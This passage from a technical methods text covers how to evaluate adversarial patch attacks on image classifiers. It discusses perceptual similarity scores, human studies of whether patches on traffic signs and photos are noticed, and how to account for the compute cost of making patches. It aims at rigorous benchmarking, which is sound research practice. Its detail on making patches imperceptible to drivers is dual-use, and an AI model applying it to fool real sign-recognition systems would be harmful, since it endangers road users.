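| Nobody can see the change | Masked PGD, IAP | The pixels it replaced | Which of these images has someone altered? |
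| The patch is visible but looks ordinary | TnT, VRAP, PS-GAN | Harmless stickers of the same size | Does anything here look out of place? |
| The patch resembles its seed | PS-GAN, VRAP, the generator of Kazoom and colleagues | The seed patch | Do these two pictures show the same thing? |

SSIM and LPIPS measure how similar two images are, so they suit the first and third properties but not the second. An ordinary flower sticker on a stop sign looks nothing like the red paint underneath, so it will score about as badly as a square of coloured noise.

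A patch can closely resemble its seed and still look out of place. A generator that reproduces a picture of a baseball almost exactly would have an excellent score against its seed, but a baseball in the middle of a road sign is odd. The score would be poor if a generator turned one scrawl into a different scrawl, even though a passer-by would find the new one no stranger than the old.

### How the similarity scores work

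Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM on the assumption that human vision has adapted to extract structure from a scene. The score compares two images through a small window, usually 11 by 11 pixels, that slides over both. At each position it is

`SSIM = ((2μμ' + C1)(2c + C2)) / ((μ² + μ'² + C1)(σ² + σ'² + C2))`

`μ` is the average pixel value in the original window, and `σ²` is the variance, which measures how much the values differ from that average. The same letters with a dash are the values for the attacked image. The covariance `c` is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. `C1` and `C2` are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The first brackets in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second brackets compare contrast and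 pattern. The final score is the average over all windows.

Three simple cases show how SSIM behaves:

| Original window | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Thick fur (`σ` = 0.2) | Faint random grain (`σ` = 0.03) | 0.99 |
| Flat paint | The same grain | 0.50 |
| Flat paint, brightness 0.5 | Brightness rises evenly to 0.6 | 0.98 |

The first two rows agree with human vision, at least in direction, because people also notice grain more easily on a smooth surface. The third row doesn't, because an evenly lighter square on flat paint is easy to see yet scores almost as well as grain hidden in fur. This mismatch matters more for GTSRB than for ImageNet, because signs consist largely of flat colour. Many programs also convert the images to grey before calculating SSIM, so a change from red to an equally bright green doesn't affect the score.

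SSIM also works poorly for small patches. The 5 by 5 pixel patch that Saxena and colleagues used on their small network is smaller than a single 11 by 11 window, so any SSIM score would include pixels that the attack never touched. Enlarging the sign image first, say from 25 by 25 to 224 by 224 pixels, doesn't solve this, because an 11-pixel window then spans only about 1.2 of the original pixels. Most windows are nearly flat, so fine grain gets a very low score.

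#### LPIPS

LPIPS replaces the window statistics with features from a neural network trained for another task, usually classification. Both images go through the network, and at several layers LPIPS scales their features, subtracts one image's from the other's and squares the differences. It then multiplies the squared differences by a learned weight for each kind of feature, averages them over positions and adds up the layers to get a distance, which is 0 for identical images.

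The weights come from human judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people a 64 by 64 pixel piece of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. They also showed people two pieces for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Network features predicted the answers much better than SSIM did. Many patch attack studies also use patches of 64 by 64 pixels, but the data is less well suited to patch attacks in another way, because the distortions included blur, noise, compression and the faults of image-processing networks but nothing from an attack on a classifier.

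This gap is serious because LPIPS relies on the kind of network that adversarial patches fool. Dutta and Zhang's results suggest the problem. Their masked PGD patches had nearly the same local SSIM, measured over the patch region rather than the whole image, on all four ImageNet victims (0.79 to 0.81). But the local LPIPS distance was 0.32 on VGG16 and only 0.19 to 0.24 on the other three. LPIPS commonly uses a VGG network. If Dutta and Zhang used that version, patches designed to disturb VGG16 may also have distorted the LPIPS scores.

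LPIPS also needs enough pixels to work with. By its last layer, the VGG version has shrunk the image 16-fold in each direction, so a 16 by 16 patch leaves a single cell and an 8 by 8 patch leaves none. Researchers can enlarge the patch first, but they should enlarge every patch in the same way, because scores change with size.

#### Other scores

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on the average squared difference between two images' pixel values and is expressed in decibels. A higher value means the images are more alike. PSNR is easy to reproduce and doesn't depend on windows or networks, so it is a good check on how far an attack changed the pixels. It measures visibility poorly because it ignores where the changes are. Zhang and colleagues give the example of blur, which looks much worse than its small pixel differences suggest.

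A colour-difference score, often written ΔE, compares pixels on a scale where equal distances are meant to look equally large. A difference of about 1 is the smallest that people can see side by side. ΔE captures colour changes that greyscale SSIM misses, which makes it useful for signs, where red and blue carry meaning. But because it treats each pixel separately, a speck in fur scores the same as a speck on clean paint if the colour difference is the same. On a tiny, blurred sign, camera noise and compression may produce differences well above 1 even without a patch.

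CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions. A CLIP-based score compares CLIP's summaries of two images, so it mostly measures whether they depict the same thing. It could help check whether a flower patch still looks like a flower, but it's less useful for a small crop of fur or sky, which may not depict anything in particular. In Dutta and Zhang's tests on VGG16, the local CLIP score was slightly better for masked PGD (73.91) than for their own patch, IAP (72.70), but their other four local scores were better for IAP. The whole-image CLIP score was also better for IAP.

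The score should not be one that a competing method optimises, because that method would have an advantage. Kazoom and colleagues train their generator against a distance between VGG16 features, which is close to what LPIPS measures. Ji and colleagues limit the colour difference of their edge patches.

### Why whole-image scores flatter patches

A patch attack leaves most of the image untouched, and the untouched part scores perfectly. Suppose the patch covers a share `a` of the image and the average SSIM inside it is `s`. Windows elsewhere compare identical pixels, so each of them scores exactly 1. If we ignore windows that straddle the patch's edge, the average over the whole image is

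`global SSIM ≈ (1 - a) × 1 + a × s = 1 - a(1 - s)`

Dutta and Zhang report local and global scores for five methods, so it's possible to check the formula. Their patches measured 84 by 84 pixels on images of 224 by 224, which makes `a` 0.141. These are the results on VGG16:

| Method | Local SSIM | Global SSIM by the formula | Global SSIM reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google patch | 0.002 | 0.860 | 0.830 |
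| LaVAN | 0.002 | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| GDPA | 0.310 | 0.903 | 0.890 |
| Masked PGD | 0.810 | 0.973 | 0.940 |
| IAP | 0.900 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The Google patch has almost nothing in common with the pixels it replaced, yet its global score of 0.83 is higher than masked PGD's *local* score of 0.81. A reader who took the first score from a paper that reports global scores and the second from one that reports local scores would wrongly conclude that the garish Google patch was harder to see.

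The edge windows explain most of the gap for the Google patch and LaVAN. An 11-pixel window centred up to five pixels outside the patch still overlaps it, so the patch affects an area of 94 by 94 pixels, or 17.6% of the image. If every window centred in that area scored zero, the global score would be 0.824, close to the reported 0.83 and 0.82.

Masked PGD's scores fit the formula less well, and edge windows can't explain the gap. Even if the whole 17.6% had the local average of 0.81, the global score would be 0.967, not 0.94. The reported scores on the two Swin Transformers, a family of vision transformers, show the same gap. Masked PGD's global scores therefore look worse than expected from its local ones, possibly because Dutta and Zhang used different settings for the two scales. IAP's scores fit the formula to within about 0.002 on all four victims.

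The distortion grows as patches get smaller. The table uses the protocol's patch sizes and adds Dutta and Zhang's.

| Patch on a 224 by 224 image | Global SSIM if the patch is nothing like the original (`s` = 0) | Global SSIM if it is fairly close (`s` = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 (0.5%) | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 32 by 32 (2.0%) | 0.980 | 0.996 |
| 64 by 64 (8.2%) | 0.918 | 0.984 |
| 84 by 84 (14.1%) | 0.859 | 0.972 |

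When a patch covers 2% of the image, even a square of random colours would get a global score of 0.98. Readers can estimate the local score by rearranging the formula to `s ≈ 1 - (1 - global) / a`, but rounding makes the estimate unreliable for small patches. A global score printed as 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, which at a patch area of 2% moves the local estimate by up to about 0.25 in either direction.

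Averaging dilutes the other scores too. For a single image, global PSNR is exactly `10 × log10(1/a)` decibels higher than local PSNR, where `a` is the fraction of the image the patch covers, because the squared error outside the patch is zero. A patch that changed every value by 16/255, masked PGD's limit, would have a PSNR of 24.0 decibels locally and 32.6 globally at 14% of the image. LPIPS is diluted less. Multiplying the Google patch's local distance of 0.76 by its area would give 0.11, but Dutta and Zhang report a global distance of 0.19. This is probably because each feature in the deeper layers depends on a large area of the image, so the patch also alters features outside its borders.

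Local scores are therefore the better basis for comparing patches, because people notice a sticker without averaging over the whole picture. However, a crop that ends exactly at the patch's edge leaves out the seam, which is often what makes a patch noticeable. Adding a border of about five pixels on each side of the crop, the same for every method, would capture the seam.

### Do the scores agree with people?

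Similarity scores predict people's judgments best when people also compare two pictures, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They are much worse at predicting whether people who see only one picture will judge it natural.

Li and colleagues asked 126 people to rate the naturalness of 2,688 simulated street scenes on a five-point scale. Each scene showed a car with its normal surface, a harmless painting or one of five attack patterns. Ordinary cars averaged 3.93, while the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. The researchers compared the human ratings with automatic scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS. On 504 real photographs, it was 0.36 for SSIM and negative for LPIPS.

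Zhang and colleagues found the reverse order, probably in part because they asked a different question. How natural a painted car looks has little to do with how closely it matches the unpainted one. Li and colleagues advise against using either score for physical attacks, although they consider SSIM the best stand-in among existing measures. They also trained a network on their human ratings. It reached a correlation of 0.75 on the simulated scenes but only 0.43 on the real photographs, so it isn't a ready replacement for human raters either.

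Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found an even weaker connection on ImageNet. They tested six attacks that recolour or redraw the whole image, and 346 people rated how real each picture looked. TOPIQ, a newer score, was the best overall of 15 similarity measures, but its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for one attack and below 0.3 for the other five. SSIM was the worst of the 15 on the attack where TOPIQ did best. A ranking that combined TOPIQ with seven automatic measures that compare whole collections of images put the attack people found most obvious in first place.

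None of these studies used small patches on traffic signs, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) found the same difficulty with satellite-type images, where SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR reacted reliably to severe damage but didn't necessarily capture what people look at when they judge realism.

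There is also no agreed score at which a change becomes invisible. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several measures, including SSIM and deep-network scores, with the points at which people begin to notice that an image has been shifted, rotated, resized or recoloured. No measure matched all the human thresholds. A claim such as "imperceptible (SSIM above 0.95)" therefore needs evidence from human viewers.

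### Human tests of adversarial patches

Dutta and Zhang ran one of the few tests of this kind on image classifiers. They showed 28 people 20 pairs of images, each with a clean image and an attacked one. Ten of the attacked images came from masked PGD and ten from IAP. For each pair, participants could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked out the masked PGD image 94.5% of the time and the IAP image 4.2% of the time.

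The difference is far too large to be chance, and the participants were well placed to notice a patch. All had a background in machine learning, 82% knew about adversarial examples, and they could compare each attacked image directly with the original. Someone who came across a single IAP image without warning would probably be even less likely to notice the patch.

The 4.2% figure still needs careful interpretation. Participants who saw no difference could answer "both clean", so the rate depends on how willing they were to guess. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing alone would have given 50%, and people in such tests often do better than chance even when they believe they saw nothing. The study also included no pairs of two clean images, so it has no false-alarm rate. The obvious masked PGD patches may have taught participants to look for that kind of pattern, making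 the IAP images seem clean by comparison. The result comes from one study with only ten images per method, and is weak evidence about traffic signs, where IAP would have fewer textured places to hide a patch.

Comparing the test results with the similarity scores shows how uneven the SSIM scale is. People nearly always found Masked PGD's patches, which had a local SSIM of about 0.8, but hardly ever found IAP's, which scored only modestly higher, between 0.90 and 0.98 depending on the victim. Below 0.8, SSIM may be ranking patches that everybody can see anyway.

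#### Eight raters out of ten

Kazoom and colleagues call a patch realistic if at least eight out of ten human raters judge that it blends naturally into the scene, without unnatural colours, and non-realistic otherwise.

A pass mark is easy to understand, but with ten raters the result is rather random. If 70% of all people would accept a patch, a panel of ten would pass it 38% of the time. If 80% would accept it, the panel would fail it 32% of the time. A method also gets the same label whether eight or ten people approved. Reporting the share of acceptances over many patches and raters would fix both problems.

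The rule has no control, so there's no telling how many untouched photographs the same raters would have rejected. Nor is it clear whether they judged the competing methods. Kazoom and colleagues' comparison marks VRAP as not realistic, although VRAP keeps its patches close to ordinary pictures such as logos. A logo can look perfectly ordinary without blending into the scene, so the label may reflect the choice of property more than the quality of the patch. Kazoom and colleagues write that they also report SSIM and LPIPS, but their tables contain no values for either. (Liu and colleagues gave no such score for PS-GAN.)

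A vote between patches doesn't need a pass mark, but it only compares the patches with each other. Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to choose the four most natural patches from mixed sets, and 34 of them chose one of the Diff-NAT patches. This is good evidence that it looked more natural than the other patches, but they were all attacks, so it could still look strange beside an ordinary picture.

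#### What clean images add

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports a user study of attacks on face-swapping software, in which 72 participants rated how noticeable the flaws in each picture were. The best attack was rated 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34.5% of cases, compared with 7.4% for untouched originals. Some of the attack's apparent flaws would therefore have been there anyway.

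That baseline varies between experiments. Fazlija and colleagues had people rate images from -2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and real photographs averaged around 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the six experiments. In the other two, where the fakes were subtler, people became more suspicious of everything, and the average for real photographs fell to 0.72 and 0.59. Ratings from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, even if the studies used the same scale and photographs.

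### A study that could settle the question

A good test needs to separate drivers from people checking a dataset, because a patch could escape notice by one group and not the other. A driver glances at a small, moving sign to read it, while someone checking a dataset may study a still photograph for as long as they like. Li and colleagues found that changing the distance, angle or light altered naturalness ratings by up to 35%, and that the less natural of two attacks overall was the more natural one at ten metres.

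| Choice | Driver's view (GTSRB) | Close look (GTSRB and ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None; the task is to read the signs | Observers know that some images have been altered |
| Presentation | Short clips of an approaching sign, shown at a realistic size | One still image at a time, without the original beside it |
| Viewing time | One second near the sign | 2.5 seconds, then a separate round without a limit |
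| Question | What did the sign say? Then: was anything unusual? | Has someone altered this image? |
| Images per observer | One critical clip after several ordinary ones | About 100, half of them clean |
| Controls | Clean signs and harmless stickers | Same |

#### Keeping observers unwarned

Once a researcher asks an observer whether anything looked unusual, that person will search every later image for something odd. Each observer can therefore give only one unwarned answer, so separate groups have to see the adversarial patch, the harmless sticker and the clean sign. With 100 people in each group, the share who report something unusual has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points. Fazlija and colleagues paid online participants £9 an hour, and at that rate 300 three-minute sessions would cost only £135 before fees. The same people can do the close-look test afterwards,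 since they will then know what the study is about.

The sign's size on the screen matters as much as the viewing time. A sign 60 centimetres across and 30 metres away looks as large as a picture 1.4 centimetres wide on a screen 70 centimetres from the eye. If the researcher enlarges the picture to 10 centimetres, the observer sees the sign as if from about four metres away.

Movement may also affect how noticeable a patch is. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes a study in which people viewed patched highway scenes on a driver-assistance monitor and said whether they would take over the controls. At the two stealthier settings, fewer than 20% said they would after seeing still images, and none did after seeing video. These answers measure whether people felt they had to act, so some may have noticed the patch and still said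 no.

The first question is what the sign said, because a patch that hides a digit so well that people also misread the sign has vandalised the sign more than it has fooled the classifier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse problem with images meant to make a computer see a sign where people see none. For one earlier method, 68% of participants also saw a real traffic sign. The question also directs attention to the digits and symbols. Ji and colleagues say drivers look there, and put their own patches at the sign's edge for that reason.

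#### Hits and false alarms

In the close-look test, the hit rate is the share of attacked images that observers call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that they call altered. Neither means much alone. If people flag 40% of attacked images and 30% of clean ones, they can barely tell them apart. If they flag 40% and 5%, many of the patches are visible. A standard measure called d′ combines the two rates:

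`d′ = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)`

The function `z` converts a rate to a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means observers can't distinguish the two kinds of image. The two examples have the same hit rate, but the first gives a d′ of 0.27 and the second 1.39. Dutta and Zhang's result lacks the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

For patches meant to look ordinary, false alarms should be measured on images with harmless stickers instead of clean images. Viewers can see a flower whether or not it is adversarial, so the test should show whether the adversarial flower arouses more suspicion than a normal one. The unaltered seed patches from the tests of attack success can serve as the harmless stickers.

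Harmless stickers are especially important on GTSRB because its images have low resolution. The protocol enlarges a sign to 224 by 224 pixels before adding the patch, so a sharp patch can end up on a blurred sign. Observers may spot the patch from its sharpness alone. A harmless sticker added in the same way shows how much of the detection rate comes from this difference in sharpness. For the driver's view, it would be better to shrink the finished image back to the sign's original size before showing it, which blurs the patch and the sign together.

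Showing that people can't see a patch requires a stricter analysis than showing that they can. Suppose that 8 of 100 unwarned observers report something odd about the patched sign and 7 of 100 about the clean one. The difference isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with the patch raising the reporting rate by about eight percentage points. Fazlija and colleagues therefore set a margin in advance, 0.2 points on their scale, and called an attack imperceptible only if the data showed that the difference was smaller. All six attacks they tested failed to meet this standard, including those that their inventors had described as hard to see.

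## Measuring what a patch costs to produce

"Seconds per patch" leaves out the time a method spends on training. A method that takes 19 seconds to make a patch can use less computing time overall than one that takes a tenth of a second, if the faster method first needs a day of training. The figure also depends on the machine and often omits failed attempts, which use computing time too.

### Set-up cost and cost per patch

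A simple model splits the total cost of `n` patches into two parts:

`C(n) = S + n × c`

`S` is the set-up cost, which the attacker incurs once before making any patches, and `c` is the added cost of each patch. Both can be measured in seconds, passes through a network or money, as long as they use the same unit.

Suppose that method A has the higher set-up cost and method B the higher cost per patch. They cost the same when `S_A + n × c_A = S_B + n × c_B`. Solving for `n` gives the break-even number:

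`n* = (S_A - S_B) / (c_B - c_A)`

If method A has the higher set-up cost but the lower cost per patch, method B costs less in total below the break-even number of patches, and method A costs less above it. If one method has both the lower set-up cost and the lower cost per patch, it always costs less.

*DUNE* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from face-swapping software, suits this formula because it lists training time separately and reports all its times for one type of graphics card, an RTX 3090. AMT-GAN, a generator-based method, needed 15.93 hours of training and then 0.20 seconds per image. PGD needed no training and took 1.11 seconds per image. AMT-GAN therefore takes less total time than PGD only after about 63,000 images. It takes less than CLIP2Protect, which needed 47.63 seconds per image, after about 1,210.

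The break-even number also depends on the victim. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time per image depends strongly on the time needed to compute gradients through the victim. A trained generator avoids that computation. Against a detector called GramNet, the paper's generator was 28 times as fast as MIG, an attack that optimises each image separately.

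The three kinds of patch method fit the model differently:

| Kind of method | Set-up cost `S` | Cost per patch `c` | Patches needed for `N` images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Usually small | A long search over many images | One per target |
| Image-specific | Close to zero | Optimisation for one image | `N` |
| Generator-based | Training, often repeated for each target | One pass, plus any search for a position | `N` |

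The search time per image for a universal patch falls as the test set grows. A five-hour search works out to 18 seconds per image on 1,000 images but only 0.36 seconds on 50,000. Most attacks need little set-up, but TnT requires the attacker to first train a network to generate images of flowers.

### How long IAP and the generator take

Dutta and Zhang report that IAP takes an average of 379 iterations and about 19 seconds per image to attack Swin Transformer Base on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor. The 379 iterations include any retries after a failure.

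Most of the extra running time comes from the search for a position. A patch of 84 by 84 pixels fits into an image of 224 by 224 at 19,881 positions, or 1,296 if it moves four pixels at a time. The score for each position is a sum over a window, so a program could get all the scores from one table of running totals with very little computation. The 19 seconds may therefore depend as much on how the program was written as on the method.

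Kazoom and colleagues report less specifically that a full run takes up to 24 hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The run includes evaluating the attack, so the set-up alone (generating patches and computing Grad-CAM maps) probably takes less time. They give the same figure for both datasets, although ImageNet's training set is about 33 times as large as GTSRB's.

The example below compares these two methods, but it is only illustrative because the hardware differs. It counts all 24 hours as set-up time, and assumes that each further patch takes 0.1 seconds and that IAP needs no set-up time.

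| Images | IAP | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| 430 (the protocol's GTSRB test) | 2.3 hours | 24.0 hours |
| 1,000 (the protocol's ImageNet test) | 5.3 hours | 24.0 hours |
| 12,630 (all GTSRB test images) | 67 hours | 24.4 hours |
| 50,000 (all ImageNet validation images) | 264 hours | 25.4 hours |

The methods take the same total time at `86,400 / (19 - 0.1)`, or about 4,570 images. Raising the assumed 0.1 seconds to a full second only increases this to 4,800. The set-up time matters much more. If half of the 24 hours went on evaluation, the number would fall to about 2,290.

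The number of targets can change which method is faster. Kazoom and colleagues' method needs a new generator for each target, so the protocol's ten targets would take ten runs, or up to 240 hours. The break-even number of images then rises to about 45,700. IAP takes the same time as before because each image still has only one target. For tests of the protocol's size, IAP therefore takes much less time, even though it looks slow.

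Tuning widens this difference. Trying 20 settings of the generator could take 20 days, even for a single target, while 20 settings of IAP on 50 images each would take a little over five hours.

### Patches per hour

Researchers who want many patches, for example to train a more robust model, sometimes report how many they can make in an hour. *IPG* (Lee, Na et al., 2025) uses this measure for Incremental Patch Generation, which makes patches that hide objects from a detector. The method optimises a patch on a random sample of about 550 images, then draws another sample and continues from the existing patch, whereas a conventional method optimises one patch on all the available images.

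On an RTX 4090, the conventional method made one patch in 49.40 hours (0.020 per hour), while Incremental Patch Generation made 25 in 112.55 hours (0.222 per hour). Lee and colleagues describe their method as up to 11.1 times as efficient, though the unrounded rates give 11.0. Its average success rate was lower, at 60.0% compared with 66.9% for the conventional patch.

The measure doesn't account for this loss of success. When Lee and colleagues reduced the sample from 550 images to 250, efficiency more than doubled to 0.478 patches per hour, but success fell to 57.9%. That may suit someone who needs varied patches, but a method that quickly produced useless patches would score even higher. They didn't run the conventional method on samples of 550 images, so it's unclear how much of the saving comes from using fewer images and how much from continuing with an existing patch.

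If a method needs set-up time, its patches per hour also depend on how many patches it makes. The measure is `n / (S + n × c)`, where `n` is the number of patches, `S` is the set-up time in hours and `c` is the additional hours per patch. The generator in the example above would average about 4 patches per hour if it made 100 patches, but 519 per hour if it made 12,630.

The time saving of 48.15% that Li and colleagues report for AdvDenoise, their diffusion method for attacking vehicle detectors, likewise applies to an order of 100 patches. The running times for one patch and for 100 are enough to estimate `S` and `c`:

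| Method | Success rate | One patch | 100 patches | Estimated `S` | Estimated `c` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 56.78% | 3.5 hours | 348 hours | 0.0 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AdvShadow | 85.28% | 4.1 hours | 405 hours | 0.1 hours | 4.0 hours |
| AdvDenoise | 82.49% | 3.7 hours | 210 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.1 hours |

AdvDenoise takes 48.15% less time to produce 100 patches than AdvShadow, the slowest method for that number, and 39.7% less than AdvPatch. AdvShadow is the fairer comparison because its success rate is much closer to AdvDenoise's. AdvPatch is faster for a single patch, but AdvDenoise is faster for two or more.

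Li and colleagues timed the attack from when they initialised the random patch, so the times leave out earlier work such as training the diffusion model. Their server had four RTX 3090 cards. If the attack used all four throughout, 210 hours of running time means 840 hours of GPU time. Their reported cost of $2,370 for the 100 patches is just the running time multiplied by a rental price of about $11.30 an hour.

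### What to record

A cost figure is hard to interpret without the following details:

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Model and number of processors, and memory used | The same attack runs at different speeds on different cards |
| Batch size | How many images the attack processes together | A batch of 64 that takes 32 seconds averages 0.5 seconds per image, but one image alone might take 10 |
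| Precision | 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic | Lower precision is often faster and uses less memory |
| Gradient steps | The average and the maximum | Most images may stop long before the limit |
| Forward and backward passes | Separate counts for the victim, any substitute and any generator | One step may need several passes |
| Queries | Every image sent to the victim, including checks on whether the attack has worked | The victim's owner may charge for queries or limit them |
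| Training data | Number of images and how often the attack uses each | More data usually means a longer search |
| Placement search | Number of positions tried and the time this takes | It can take longer than optimising the patch |
| Failed attempts | The cost of images on which the attack never works | The attacker pays for these as well |
| Restarts | Their number, and whether the other figures include them | Three extra attempts can quadruple the cost |

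Time spent before the main optimisation is especially easy to miss. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), a paper about attacks on reconstructed 3D scenes, describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier attack, StealthAttack. The published time for StealthAttack was about 25 minutes, but the reproduction also needed about two and a half hours of preparation per scene, which made the total about seven times the published figure.

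#### Why passes and queries are easier to compare than seconds

A forward pass runs an image through a network to get its output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. For a given network and image size, each pass takes the same amount of arithmetic on a laptop as in a data centre. The time it takes depends on the graphics card, the software and what else the machine is running.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses forward and backward passes to compare 102 implementations of attacks that alter the whole image. A small program around the victim model counts every pass and stops the attack at a shared limit. It then takes the best result the attack found, whereas many attacks return only their last one. The attack's own code doesn't need to change, so this should work just as well for patches.

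Counting steps isn't an adequate substitute for counting passes. As Cinà and colleagues explain, some attacks restart or search for good settings during the run, so a single step can involve several passes. The four altered versions of each image that Ji and colleagues use per step have the same effect: with 1,000 training images and 100 epochs, they take 400,000 forward passes through the victim instead of 100,000. (Their cost formula also multiplies the generator's work by four, but in their algorithm it runs only once per step.)

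Pass counts are comparable only for the same victim, since one pass through ViT-B/16 takes roughly four times as much arithmetic as one through ResNet-50. They also leave out work that doesn't involve the victim, such as running a diffusion model. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), two attacks made the same 360 queries per image, yet one took at least 4.5 times as long as the other. Reporting both passes and seconds is best, as in *STROKE* (2026), where the competing black-box attacks ran on identical hardware with the same batching and the same way of counting queries.

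For a black-box attack, the number of queries may matter more than the computing time. Dutta and Zhang's black-box variant of IAP first takes 400 steps on a substitute ResNet-50, then 200 steps in which it estimates the gradient from the victim model's outputs, using at most 12,000 queries per image. Its untargeted success rate was between 89% and 97% on five victim models. If a service accepted one query per second, a single image could take three hours and 20 minutes, however fast the attacker's machine was.

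### The cost of reaching a given success rate

Comparing average times is unfair if one method stops at 80% success and another continues to 98%. Researchers can instead fix a success rate and measure what each method needs to reach it. Dutta and Zhang's tests of different step limits show how the answer depends on the rate chosen. These tests used a patch covering 6% of the image, again with Swin Transformer Base as the victim:

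| Step limit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 86.0% |
| 1,000 | 94.2% |
| 1,500 | 96.2% |
| 2,500 | 98.0% |
| 3,500 | 98.6% |

IAP needs a limit of between 1,000 and 1,500 steps to reach a 95% success rate, and about 2,500 to reach 98%. It doesn't reach 99% within 3,500 steps, so the limit needed for that rate is unknown.

Raising the limit adds fewer steps than these numbers might suggest, because most images don't need the extra steps. If every image stopped at its first success, as the protocol requires, only 5.8% would continue beyond 1,000 steps. Ignoring restarts, a limit of 3,500 would then add at most about 79 steps per image on average. Dutta and Zhang continued until the target label reached 90% confidence, so their average probably rose by more.

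For a generator or a universal patch, the equivalent is a plot of success on the tuning images against the total computation so far. Ji and colleagues found that success on two of their four victims was still rising after 100 epochs, so their results don't show how much computation the method needs to reach its best success rate.

#### Easy and hard images

A few hard images can account for most of an attack's queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a black-box attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 that used 2,350 queries on average, although half of the images needed no more than 12. The other half must therefore have needed at least 4,688 on average. Papers should report both the median, which describes a typical image, and the mean, which determines the total number of queries.

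Time varies in the same way when an attack stops early on easy cases. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), one stage of an attack took 7.0 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8.9 seconds. A timing test on a few images could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Using the same images for every method helps, as it does with success rates.

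Leaving failures out of the average can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two methods attack 1,000 images with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Both succeed on 900 easy images after 100 steps each. On the other 100 images, method A fails after using all 1,000 steps, while method B succeeds after 900. Averaged over successes only, A takes 100 steps and B takes 180, so A looks much faster. Averaged over all the images, A takes 190 steps and B still takes 180, so B is slightly faster, and it also succeeds on more images.

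## Weighing success, appearance and cost together

Most patch methods have a setting that trades success against appearance, so a single pair of success and appearance scores reflects the setting as much as the method. Liu and colleagues showed this for PS-GAN on GTSRB. With unaltered scrawls on the signs, the victim classifier labelled 85.6% of the images correctly. As they let the patches differ more from the scrawls, its accuracy fell to 12.5%, 10.9%, 7.8% and finally 1.5%.

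They also compared PS-GAN with two older attacks, using a tight and a loose limit on distortion. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Method | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PS-GAN, tight limit | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PS-GAN, loose limit | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Google patch | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| LaVAN | 3.1% | 4.7% |

PS-GAN is the weakest attack on both datasets with the tight limit, but with the loose limit it is the strongest on GTSRB and level with LaVAN on ImageNet. A comparison using only one limit could therefore have ranked PS-GAN first or last.

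The sweep is rough. Liu and colleagues illustrate the distortion with pictures but give no numbers for it, so readers can't plot accuracy against distortion. The four accuracies under attack also match whole numbers of images out of 64, which was their batch size. If they did test on 64 images, the drop from 12.5% to 10.9% was a single image. The overall pattern is clearer, since the least distorted patches account for 73.1 of the 84.1 points of lost accuracy and further distortion adds only 11.

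### Drawing a curve instead of a point

To get a curve, a tester runs each method on the same images at several settings, most directly by varying the appearance constraint, and plots success against a local appearance score. Wang and Wang found that VRAP fooled VGG16 on every ImageNet test image with a pixel limit of 16 (on a scale of 255), and on more than 95% with a limit of 8. Someone who saw only the result for 16 would overestimate how much distortion VRAP needs.

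Some settings affect the result so little that plotting success against appearance as they vary would give nearly identical points. When Dutta and Zhang raised the weight on IAP's perceptual penalty from 0 to 13, the success rate stayed between 98.8% and 99.1%, and the local LPIPS distance between 0.108 and 0.111.

Changing the number of steps works better. In tests of IAP's step limit at a patch area of 6%, raising the limit from 500 to 3,500 steps increased success by 12.6 points and lowered local SSIM from 0.870 to 0.834. Each point on a curve plotted from such results should be labelled with its cost.

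The ranking of two attacks can change with patch size, in which case neither is better overall. Li and Ji varied the patch area for GDPA, LaVAN and two versions of ROA, an attack that uses a grey square to look for a good position before it optimises the pattern. In targeted attacks on American road signs, LaVAN had the highest success rate of the four when the patch covered 5% of the image (80.9%) and the lowest when it covered 10% (89.9%). GDPA's success rates were 77.5% and 92.8%. Li and Ji gave LaVAN only 50 steps, so more steps might have changed the order again.

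As with tuning, every method should have the same number of settings.

### Dominance

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Nobody has to decide how much each measure matters, which makes dominance a good first check. Dutta and Zhang's results for 1,000 ImageNet images, with Swin Transformer Base as the victim and patches covering 14% of the image, give a clear example:

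| Method | Targeted success | Local LPIPS | Methods that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
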